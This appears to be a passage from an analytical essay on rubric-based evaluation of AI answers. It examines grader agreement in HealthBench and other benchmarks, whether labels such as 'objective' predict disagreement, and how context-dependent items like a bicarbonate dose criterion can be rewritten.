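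κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The version used here, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two labelers. Its Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each class's share of the labels. On average, the models labeled about 79% of requirements normative. If the rest were split evenly between factual and procedural, Pₑ would be 0.79² + 0.105² + 0.105², or about 0.65.

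A kappa of 0.43 conventionally counts as moderate agreement. The models also differed in how often they used the normative label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied it to 91.2% of requirements, GPT 5.2 to 76.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 70.6%. A developer who sent all the other requirements to a cheaper check would therefore send more than three times as many with Gemini's labels as with Claude's.

The kappa is low partly because few requirements are factual. With three classes of equal size, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The labelers were models, and trained people with clear definitions might do better. But if capable labelers often disagree about which requirements are factual, the label can't very reliably predict how graders will behave.

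### Where the variation in verdicts comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to find out what physicians' verdicts depend on. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) among its possible sources.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion: physicians mark some criteria met more often than others | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
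| Physician: some physicians are more lenient than others | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

The criterion's share is 0.0286 ÷ 0.1807, or 15.8%. The physician's share is so small that replacing the strictest physicians would change little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

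The 15.8% is the share of variance that the criterion accounts for, and it does not measure disagreement. Even if the physicians all agreed that every answer met one criterion and failed another, the criterion would account for all the variance.

The 81.8% includes differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians. If one answer tells a patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, physicians' verdicts on the two ought to differ. The model has no term for the individual answer, so that difference ends up in "everything else". The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. When nearly every case has two graders, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11. So about three-quarters of the 0.1477 comes from physicians who disagree about the same answer, and the rest probably reflects real differences between answers. Borgohain and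 Mariathas interpret the whole 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgment, which seems too strong.

They also tested disagreement directly. If *m* of a case's *n* graders mark the criterion met and *f* mark it not met, the proportion of pairs that disagree is

D = 2*mf* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

For five graders who split four to one, D is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. Differences among the 34 criteria explained 3.6% of the variance in D and up to 6.9% of the variance in other measures of disagreement.

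This result limits how much of the disagreement any label on these criteria could explain. All the cases under one criterion share its label, so the label can't explain more than the criterion itself does.

A small share of variance can still correspond to differences that matter in practice. On the simplest measure, whether the graders were unanimous, the criterion accounted for 3.9% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases under a criterion with a disagreement rate one standard deviation below average, and on about 31% under a criterion one standard deviation above. Knowing the criterion barely helps predict a single disagreement, but a twofold difference in rates might help a developer decide where to add a second grader.

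### Axis, theme and normative wording

Borgohain and Mariathas then added HealthBench's labels (the theme, the axis and a finer category) to the model, and the criterion's share of the variance fell from 15.8% to 10.5%. The labels therefore partly explain why answers meet some criteria more often than others. But the unexplained variance changed by only 0.12% of its original value, which is well within chance (p = 0.83).

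The second result is less informative than it looks because the model already had a term for every criterion, and each criterion has only one axis. Adding the axis could therefore hardly have reduced the remainder. The limit of 3.6% to 6.9% is better evidence that axis labels predict little of the disagreement here.

Disagreement rates vary more by theme than those figures might suggest. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about handling uncertainty. The highest rate is more than one and a half times the lowest, though Borgohain and Mariathas call the range narrow. They don't report rates by axis, which would have been the simplest way to compare accuracy with communication quality.

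Their test of normative wording is more relevant to the difference between facts and judgments. For each criterion, they calculated the share of its requirements that the three models had labeled normative. Criteria with higher shares produced more disagreement (p = 0.005), while the lengths of the criterion and the answer made no clear difference.

The effect is small. The odds of disagreement (cases with disagreement divided by cases without) rose by a factor of about 1.22 for each standard deviation of normative wording, which is equivalent to a rise from the overall rate of 22.5% to about 26%. The pseudo R-squared, which measures how much better a prediction fits than one that gives every case the average rate, was 1.2%. Across the 34 criteria, the correlation between normative wording and disagreement was 0.31, which could be chance (p = 0.073).

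The labels predict disagreement between graders in the expected direction, but only very weakly. The models may have misclassified some requirements, which would make the measured link weaker than the true one.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

A tag on the conversation predicted disagreement better than wording did. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on tags for the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations. Uncertainty is reducible if more information could remove it, because context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous, and irreducible if the medical question itself is ambiguous.

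| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39 when context is missing and 0.132 ÷ 0.868 = 0.15 when there is no uncertainty. The odds ratio is 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Another set of tags, which record whether a conversation contains enough context, showed a similar pattern. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

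Suppose a parent writes that their child has a fever but doesn't give the child's age, and the criterion requires the answer to recommend an appropriate level of care. A fever in a newborn is an emergency, but in a ten-year-old it often isn't. Two physicians who assume different ages may disagree about whether the answer meets the criterion, even though they agree about what care a fever requires at each age.

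The result for medical ambiguity is more surprising. This may be because graders can often check how an answer handles an open question without resolving the question themselves. A physician who doesn't know which of two treatments is better can still check whether the answer states that the evidence is unsettled.

The comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, and conversations with missing context may have criteria that are harder to mark. Even so, the pseudo R-squared for the tags was only 3.4%. The tags also apply to the whole conversation, so two cases with the same criterion, and therefore the same item labels, can have different tags.

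Disagreement also depended on the answer. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases when an answer met nearly every criterion, and in 38.5% when it met fewer than half. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since unanimous "met" verdicts leave no room for disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for the overlap between the two measures, an answer's quality still explained 3.0% of the disagreement, so the same criterion can be harder to apply to some answers than to others.

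### What the HealthBench data can't show

The main weakness of the study as a test of labels is its narrow range of criteria. The three models, by majority vote, classed 70.3% of the requirements as normative, leaving less than a third as factual or procedural. This limited variation makes it harder to tell whether the labels predict disagreement between graders.

Plainly mechanical criteria seem to be missing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model look for criteria that any of four simple programs could check. The programs detected repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting faults and overlap with a source text. The model found none among HealthBench's 34 criteria or among 41 others from tests of summaries and conversation. Four programs are too few to rule out every mechanical check, but the result suggests that word limits and similar items are rare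 or absent. Without such items, Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't compare the easiest checks with the hardest.

The number of graders is another limit. In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a mark, so most disagreements are ties. If 90% of all physicians would mark a case met, a random pair would still disagree 18% of the time. A single tie therefore can't show whether physicians are evenly divided or one of the two misread a sentence. Averaging over thousands of cases reduces this problem but doesn't show which cases physicians in general would disagree about.

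No physician marked the same case twice, either. Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have given a different verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined slides with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Evidence that the labels do predict agreement

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* reports a difference that seems to favor the labels. It also labels items as explicit or implicit, but uses the terms differently from *LifeSearch*. Here an implicit item depends on knowledge that a native speaker has but the item doesn't state. Experts wrote rubrics for 103 prompts about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and graded 302 answers from three models. Five judges then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but no judge graded answers from its own company's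 models.

The table gives the average distance between a judge's score and the expert's, in percentage points.

| Judge | Linguistic prompts | Cultural prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.2 | 12.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen Plus | 11.5 | 13.3 | 1.8 |

All five judges were further from the expert on cultural prompts. The paper attributes this to implicit items, which require a judge to imagine how a native speaker would react instead of looking for a particular word.

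That explanation may be right, but the figures compare types of prompt, not types of item, and the paper leaves the comparison by item to future work. Judges could do badly on a cultural prompt without misjudging an implicit item. One cultural prompt in the paper asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, whose nicknames come from their red and green colors. In the rubric for one answer, ten of the eleven items are explicit. The only implicit item, which requires authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, is worth 4 of the 37 points. A wrong verdict on it would move the score by about 11 percentage points, compared with 27 for a wrong verdict on the red note's nickname.

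Only one expert graded each answer, so the study can't show whether two experts would have agreed. Per answer, the experts recorded cultural misattribution about 117 times as often for Iraqi Arabic as for Egyptian Arabic, ambiguous framing about 39 times as often, and hallucination (invented content) only 1.7 times as often. According to the paper, this suggests that the two groups of experts differed in strictness on matters of judgment but not on invented facts. However, the groups graded different answers, so some of the contrast may come from the models.

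*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* provides a better comparison because the same three people rated the same 1,182 answers on three criteria. The answers were in eight Indian languages and covered health, finance and everyday life. Five model judges also rated them. The figures are correlations, where 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Criterion | Label in the paper | Between two people | Between a judge and a person |
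|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | Objective | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | Subjective | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | Subjective | 0.364 | 0.239 |

People agreed more on the objective criterion, and judges came much closer to human agreement on it, as we would expect if the label were useful. But there is only one objective criterion, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to objectivity. For example, raters had three possible scores for task quality and only two for hallucinations, which can affect a correlation.

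The label on hallucinations is also hard to defend. Whether an answer contains invented facts seems like a question of fact, and the Arabic benchmark calls hallucination its most objective type of error. If "factual" is the better label, the table shows low agreement on a factual criterion, which would fit the earlier point that graders have difficulty checking truth without a reference.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* also illustrates its distinction with eight examples. They are questions from users, not rubric items.

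| Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|
| Which documents does someone need to open a bank account? | How can a patient complain about a health center that demands money? |
| Why do a woman's parents pay for her first childbirth in Telugu tradition? | Which department should stitch a nine-year-old's cut forehead to avoid a large scar? |
| What is the difference between a debit card and a credit card? | Can pets cause allergies, and what everyday precautions help? |
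| How does the Kannada of North Karnataka differ from that of Bengaluru? | What are the risks of a normal delivery after a Caesarean? |

For the questions about bank documents and Kannada, all five judges and all three people gave identical scores for task quality. The subjective questions show the models' tendency to overlook a user's circumstances. For the question about a cut forehead, the paper contrasts a narrow recommendation to see a plastic surgeon with advice that also considers doctors who are easier to reach.

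We can learn little from these examples about labels on items, because an author can write either kind of item for the same question. The researchers also picked the examples by hand and describe them as "grounding rather than evidence."

Smaller studies have mixed results. In *SocraticRepair* (2026), a study of programming tutors, a student and a model judge scored 40 tutoring turns. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for technical correctness and 0.66 for adapting feedback to the learner. Agreement was higher for technical correctness, as expected, but with one student and 40 turns the difference could easily be chance.

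Rao and Callison-Burch found nearly the reverse when they had 50 examples labeled a second time. Kappa was 0.870 for naturalness, 0.622 for factual accuracy and 0.506 for response length. Disagreements on factual accuracy were usually about whether an omission counted as an error. The length criterion required judging whether an answer was too brief or just right, whereas a 200-word limit would have left almost nothing to dispute.

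Agreement on the same criterion can also vary by task. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, classifies a criterion about the conclusion as formal. Human raters had extremely low agreement on it in one of four writing tasks and ordinary agreement in the other three.

### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would need many more items, with similar numbers of mechanical items, presence checks, truth checks and judgment items. If items of the same kind differ from one another by about 8 percentage points, as the HealthBench figures suggest, 100 items of each kind, with enough verdicts on each, would give the difference between two kinds to within roughly 2 points. Several people would label every item by axis, tier and objectivity before seeing any verdicts.

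A test of whether the labels predict disagreement between graders would have to include items that require subjective preferences or missing information. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* leaves these items out of its test set because it compares judges with firm human verdicts. That makes sense for testing judges, but it leaves no subjective items to compare with the objective ones.

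At least ten qualified people should mark each case, and they should apply every kind of item to the same answers, including borderline ones. Some should mark the same cases again weeks later, to show how often graders disagree with themselves. All graders should note the passage or source that settled each verdict, because an item is checkable only if graders have a procedure for checking it and agree on the result.

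Model judges can't replace human graders. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the parts of a news-summary rubric on which five model judges disagreed most. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A label that predicted only the judges' agreement might therefore reflect tendencies that the models share.

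Some items should come in pairs that differ only in wording, such as "states that the maximum dose is 1,200 mg" and "gives the correct maximum dose", to separate the effect of the label from the effect of how an author writes the item. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, shows why these effects are hard to separate afterwards. Kappa between judges was 0.15 higher with a rubric based on observable events, such as whether the agent created a certain file first, than with a vaguer one. But experts wrote the clearer rubric, while a language model wrote the vaguer one and included twice as many items, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

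The researchers could then compare disagreement rates across labels and see whether the labels predict disagreement on new items by other authors. A label would be worth keeping for this purpose if it still helped once they knew which checking task an item involved. It should also compete with a simple trial. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each item a score based on how often all the judges agree when they apply it:

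score = (1 + number of answers with full agreement) ÷ (2 + number of answers tried)

An item with full agreement on nine of ten answers scores 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83. If human graders' verdicts on ten answers predicted later disagreement much better than the label "objective" did, a developer who could afford to collect those verdicts would have little use for the label.

The published data from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) might support a partial test. They include 1,539 rubric scores from practicing lawyers on 30 legal tasks, and each task has answers at three levels of quality. If the scores are evenly spread, each answer has about 17 scores, far more than HealthBench's usual two. The rubrics cover structure, style and substance, and deduct points for invented or irrelevant material. Someone would still have to label the items without looking at the scores, and add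 mechanical items if there are too few.

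## Items that look factual but depend on context

A rubric item can name an exact figure and still rest on a choice that another expert would make differently. Gunjal and colleagues give an example from RaR-Medicine, their collection of medical questions. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is dangerously acidic. The question gives four blood measurements, including a base deficit of 40, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

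The reference answer estimates his total shortage of bicarbonate in milliequivalents (mEq), a unit of chemical quantity. It multiplies the base deficit by his weight and a constant:

40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

The answer then recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction can harm the patient. GPT-4o turned it into seven rubric items. One essential item requires the formula, and an important item requires the steps that lead to 780. Another essential item requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

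Anyone with a calculator can confirm the 780, but the reference answer includes no calculation for the 150, which is about a fifth of the total. It describes the 150 as prudent and in line with clinical guidelines, but doesn't name a guideline. A doctor may not have chosen the figure, since Gunjal and colleagues say reference answers come from experts or stronger language models.

The dose item is still easy to grade because the grader only has to check whether the response states the dose. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' aim that graders should need no outside context or specialist knowledge. The reference answer already contains the clinical decision.

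### Defensible answers that lose points

Doctors could reasonably approach this patient in several ways. A familiar rule of thumb is to give half of the calculated amount first, which here would be 390 mEq. Another common formula uses the difference between the patient's measured bicarbonate, 5 mEq per liter, and the normal value of about 24. It gives 0.5 × 65 × (24 − 5), or about 618 mEq. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the choice of formula is partly a convention.

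Whether to give bicarbonate also depends on the cause of the acidosis, which the question doesn't mention. If the man has diabetic ketoacidosis, the main treatment is insulin and fluids, and many doctors would not give bicarbonate at his blood pH of 7.05. If he has lost bicarbonate through severe diarrhea, the case for replacing it is stronger.

The table shows scores for five possible answers, calculated with the weighted sum and training weights from Gunjal and colleagues, assuming that the answers miss only the items listed and that the pitfall item gives credit for mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

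| Answer | Items missed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates 780 mEq and gives 150 | None | 1.00 |
| Calculates 780 mEq and gives half of it | Dose | 0.81 |
| Calculates 618 mEq with the other formula and gives 150 | Formula, steps | 0.68 |
| Gives no bicarbonate until doctors know the cause | Formula, steps, dose, reason for partial correction | 0.36 |
| Calculates 780 mEq and gives all of it | Steps (which must end in a reduced dose), dose, reason for partial correction, need for caution, risk of overcorrection | 0.32 |

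The answer that recommends waiting for a diagnosis scores almost as badly as the one that gives the full amount, even though the reference answer warns against giving the full amount. Training on such scores would do little to teach a model the difference between the two answers.

Even "about 150" leaves room for disagreement. A dose of 2 mEq per kilogram comes to 130 mEq, and the item doesn't say whether that is close enough. A careful doctor might also question the base deficit of 40, which looks too large because the man's bicarbonate is only 19 mEq per liter below normal. An answer that pointed this out and used a smaller number would miss the required 780.

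The rubric may still suit an examination with a fixed answer key, where requiring 150 mEq would test whether a student had learned what the course taught. The same requirement is a poor test of advice to a doctor with a real patient.

### What the right verdict can depend on

Dose is only one example. The items below all sound factual, but each could deserve a different verdict in different circumstances.

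| Source of dependence | Item | How the verdict could change |
|---|---|---|
| Date | States that Plan A costs $20 a month | The company raises the price |
| Person | Recommends 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day | The patient is a small child or is allergic to penicillin |
| Place | States that the blood alcohol limit for drivers is 0.08% | The driver is in Utah, where the limit is 0.05% |
| Audience | Contains no unexplained technical terms | "Escrow" needs explaining to a first-time home buyer but not to a property lawyer |
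| Contested evidence | Correctly states whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment | Graders trust different economic studies |
| Facts the prompt leaves out | States that the tenant must give 30 days' notice | The lease requires 60 |

These sources can overlap. A child's weight is a fact about a person, and it is also missing from the prompt if the parent doesn't mention it. The price of a plan can depend on the country as well as the date.

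Unlike the other items, those that depend on contested evidence can't be settled by more detail about the user. A grader can settle the tenant item by seeing the lease, but the writer of the minimum-wage item has to either choose a side or change what the item tests. "States that studies disagree about the effect on employment" is a presence check that economists on both sides could mark the same way. In the HealthBench data, too, missing context was associated with more disagreement, while medical ambiguity was not.

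Labels for accuracy or objectivity don't distinguish these cases. An annotator could reasonably call the items about the price, dose, alcohol limit and notice period objective, because each concerns a fact, but the label doesn't record which date, patient, state or lease the item's author had in mind.

### Subjective, ungrounded and rigid items

Rubric writers can mistake a missing fact for a matter of taste, or an arbitrary restriction for precision. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, classifies rubric faults in a way that helps separate these problems. Three experts developed the classification by criticizing 85 rubrics, some written by people and some generated automatically.

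An item is subjective if it relies on a word such as "clear" or "professional" without examples or a rule for deciding when the word applies. An item is ungrounded if a grader could in principle check it, but it lacks the expected answer, the permitted tolerance or a limit on how much to check. "All facts are true" is ungrounded because it doesn't specify which facts to examine, which sources to trust or how many errors to allow. An item that requires exactly 20 pages can also be ungrounded, because the page count depends on the font and margins.

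A rigid item requires something narrower than the task does. The first version of the classification groups rigid items with misaligned ones, which test the wrong thing or assume facts missing from the prompt, such as the user's jurisdiction or audience. The later version separates the two. Both versions also treat deducting points for reasonable caveats as a fault. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, deducts points when an answer says that the dose depends on the cause.

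One price item can show all three faults:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Sound | States that Plan A costs $20 a month as of June 30, 2026 |
| Subjective | Gives a good idea of what Plan A costs |
| Ungrounded | Gives the correct price of Plan A |
| Rigid | Gives the price as "USD 20.00/month" in the opening sentence |

The rigid version is the easiest to grade, and a program could do it. But it would fail an answer that gives the right price in the second sentence. The bicarbonate dose item has the same fault, because it accepts only one dose where doctors could defend several. It is mostly grounded, since it supplies the expected figure but not the tolerance, and it isn't subjective.

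Qi and colleagues report how many rubrics contained each fault. A rubric counts if even one of its items has the fault, so the figures don't measure the share of items that were faulty.

| Fault | Human-written rubrics | Automatically generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% |

Human authors left fewer subjective terms unanchored but more often asked for the wrong thing or for something too narrow. This pattern would make sense if people who try to be precise sometimes choose the wrong details, but the comparison can't establish that because the two groups of rubrics came from different collections with different tasks. The percentages would also fit groups of only 19 and 30 rubrics, in which case the gap for ungrounded items would be 8 out of 19 against 14 out of 30, which could easily be chance.

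The experts didn't always agree about the faults either. Their average kappa was 0.73 for ungrounded rubrics, 0.59 for subjective ones and 0.57 for misaligned or rigid ones. To decide whether an item is too narrow, a reviewer needs an idea of what other good answers might look like, so someone who knows only one way to treat acidosis could easily miss the problem in the dose item.

Language models had more trouble with missing facts. When GPT-5.2 looked for the faults, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.861 for subjective rubrics, 0.750 for misaligned or rigid ones and 0.444 for ungrounded ones. The *Hitchhikers Guide* reports a similar result from a different test, in which researchers damaged sound rubrics on purpose and had models, each playing an expert in the task's field, judge whether the items were essential. Making items rigid lowered the ratings sharply, but removing the expected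 answers had little effect. This makes sense, because "gives the correct price" still sounds like an essential requirement when the grader has no price to check against.

### Writing the fact and its date into the item

The most direct way to fix an ungrounded item is to give the grader the missing information. In *LifeSearch*, Wang and colleagues have experts verify facts against authoritative sources and include the value, unit, date and permitted tolerance where they matter. Their example is the price of a fictional Plan A on June 30, 2026. About 40% of the items in *LifeSearch* name a number, an event or a document.

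An item's date must also fit the request. If a user asks for the price without giving a date, an item that requires June's price will fail an answer that correctly gives October's. Wang and colleagues therefore discard requests that assume an unstated recent event, such as a question about why a product has recently become more expensive. Their experts add a time period to other requests that need one, so that the rubric and the research system use the same date.

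If the item includes a price and its date, the judge can grade old and new answers by the same standard, but someone has to pay for the expert's research.

A fact tied to a specific date can also become harder to find later. One *LifeSearch* task asked for a profile of a GitHub software project as of July 20, 2026. Its rubric mentions 99,065 stars, which users give to projects they like. A research system based on DeepSeek-V4 Pro reported 103,146, about 4% more, with a note that GitHub supplied only current figures and that these were from August 21.

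The judge passed the report on the item that mentioned the stars, because that item only required the report to distinguish two measures of popularity and gave the number as an example. The judge failed the report on another item, which required all information to be up to July 20, the cutoff set in the request. But the system could no longer get July's number from the source it used, and the difference between that number and the current one will grow each month. A later system might score worse only because it ran later, unless it could find an archived copy.

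The verdict also depended on the system disclosing its dates. The judge could not look up the project's history, and it cited the August dates in the report. If the report had given the same number without a date, the judge would have had less reason to fail it. A rubric author could reduce this problem by requiring a date next to each figure, so that an undated number would also lose the point.

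A tolerance doesn't solve the problem by itself. The August figure would pass with a 5% margin but fail with a 2% margin. The author first has to decide whether the margin should allow for rounding or for changes over time. A 5% margin might be harmless for a project's popularity but misleading for an election result.

Making an ungrounded item more precise can make it rigid without turning a choice into a fact. Adding "as of June 30, 2026" and "plus or minus 10 mEq" to the dose item would make graders more consistent, but a doctor who gives 390 mEq would still fail it.

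### Stating conditions and accepting alternatives

When the right answer depends on the user's circumstances, the author can state the condition in the item. If the user says she is driving in Utah, "states that the limit in Utah is 0.05%" is unambiguous. If she doesn't say where she is, the same item relies on information missing from the prompt, and Qi and colleagues would class it as misaligned.

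An author could instead write "gives a limit and names the place where it applies". This wording accepts correct answers for both Utah and Nevada, so the author doesn't have to guess where the user lives. However, the item no longer includes the expected figure, so an answer that gives Utah's limit as 0.2% would meet it. A table of limits would fix this, but the author would have to keep it up to date. The author could also reward an answer for asking where the user is driving, though this would be useful only if the user could reply.

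Wang and colleagues deal with open-ended recommendations by accepting valid alternatives. Items about particular examples are optional unless the user asked for those examples, and other items test whether the answer compares the options and meets the user's constraints. If someone asks for a restaurant suitable for a vegetarian birthday dinner, the answer shouldn't have to name the rubric author's favorite. A list of acceptable restaurants would be fairer, but it would probably omit some good ones and become outdated as restaurants close.

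Making an example optional reduces the harm from the author's preference but doesn't remove it. An answer with a different, equally good example still loses the point, though the point usually counts for less. Dropping the example avoids this but may leave a requirement so general that almost any answer meets it.

### Splitting a check from a judgment

Some items combine a fact with a decision based on it. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a user with $25 a month is choosing between two subscription plans. Under their rules, the price of Plan A and the recommendation are separate items, so a grader can confirm the price even if the advice is debatable. Another item covers how the lower price supports the recommendation, so the grader must follow an argument as well as find a number.

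Splitting the item lets a developer report the price and the reasoning separately and send them to different checks, but judging the reasoning is no easier than before and may need an expert. The rubric's author also has to divide the weight between the items. An answer that gets the price wrong and bases its advice on that price could lose points on both items for one mistake.

In the bicarbonate rubric, Gunjal and colleagues already have separate items for the calculation and the dose. The split doesn't help much because the dose item still requires a single number, as if the dose were another result of the calculation.

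### Letting the judge abstain

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch) gives the judge a third verdict, "cannot assess", for when an answer doesn't contain enough information to judge an item. The developer chooses how this verdict affects the score. The SKIP setting leaves the item out of the calculation, while ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL assign it a value.

Suppose a rubric has items worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The answer meets the 3-point item and fails the 2-point one, and the judge can't assess the 5-point item.

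| Treatment of the 5-point item | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3 ÷ 5 | 0.60 |
| Give no credit | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.30 |
| Give half credit | 5.5 ÷ 10 | 0.55 |

The same verdicts can therefore produce a score of 0.30 or 0.60. Leaving the item out seems fair if the prompt or rubric is at fault, since the answer can't supply the missing fact. Rao and Callison-Burch left such items out of their benchmark runs unless they noted otherwise. However, the judge may then score two answers to the same prompt on different sets of items, and if it can't assess any item, the score is 0.

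In training, leaving out items that the judge can't assess could also reward vagueness. A model might learn to word a claim too loosely to assess when a clear claim would risk losing points. Giving no credit for these items removes this incentive, but it also penalizes an answer when the rubric's author forgot to include the answer key.

*Autorubric* requires the judge to explain every verdict. When the judge can't assess an item, a developer could use the explanation to tell whether the answer is unclear, the item is ungrounded, or the prompt is incomplete. If the judge can't assess the same item for nearly every answer, the item probably needs rewriting. But an item may need rewriting even if the judge never abstains, because an item like the one about 150 mEq supplies everything needed for a confident verdict.

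### Rewriting the bicarbonate item

The reference answer uses 150 mEq to avoid correcting the acidosis too quickly, so the dose item should be rewritten to reject an immediate dose of 780 mEq but accept other cautious treatments.

The next step is to replace the single figure with a range from L to U. Doctors would have to set these limits, preferably from a named guideline, and the author should record the source and date. The rewritten item has to allow for the missing diagnosis, and a separate item can assess the doctor's reasoning.

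| Stage | Wording | Suitable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential, presence check, context-dependent |
| With a range | Recommends between L and U mEq over the first four hours | Essential, presence check, context-dependent |
| With the missing condition | Recommends between L and U mEq over the first four hours, or says that the decision depends on the cause and names a cause that would change it | Essential, presence check, with the guideline's date |
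| Separate item for the reasoning | Gives sound clinical reasons for the choice, based on this patient's measurements | Important, judgment item |

An item that gives only the range still depends on context, because it would fail an answer that withholds bicarbonate until doctors know the cause. With the added condition, that answer passes. The condition also makes the item longer and easier for a judge to misread, but graders can still check it by looking for a dose or a named cause.

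If the range includes 150 and 390 but not 780, the item now accepts every treatment in the earlier table except giving the full amount at once. The items about the formula and the steps to 780 would need similar changes, or an answer that used the other formula would still lose points. The new reasoning item also overlaps with the old one about partial correction, so the author should combine them.

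Even after the rewrite, an answer could meet the essential item by saying that treatment depends on the cause and mentioning ketoacidosis, while offering no further help. The judgment item is meant to catch such answers, but the grader must know enough medicine to tell a good reason from an evasion.

An author who wants a single correct dose can instead add a hospital protocol and the cause of the acidosis to the prompt. The protocol could then determine the dose, and any careful reader could check it. However, the question would test whether a model can apply a protocol rather than whether it notices that the cause is missing.

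The dose item could reasonably be labeled "objective" both before and after the repair, since graders can look for a stated dose in either version. A label for context dependence would show that the original needed attention. For the repaired item, the author would need to record the source of the range and the date for reviewing it, because a new guideline could make L or U wrong even if the rubric's wording stays the same.
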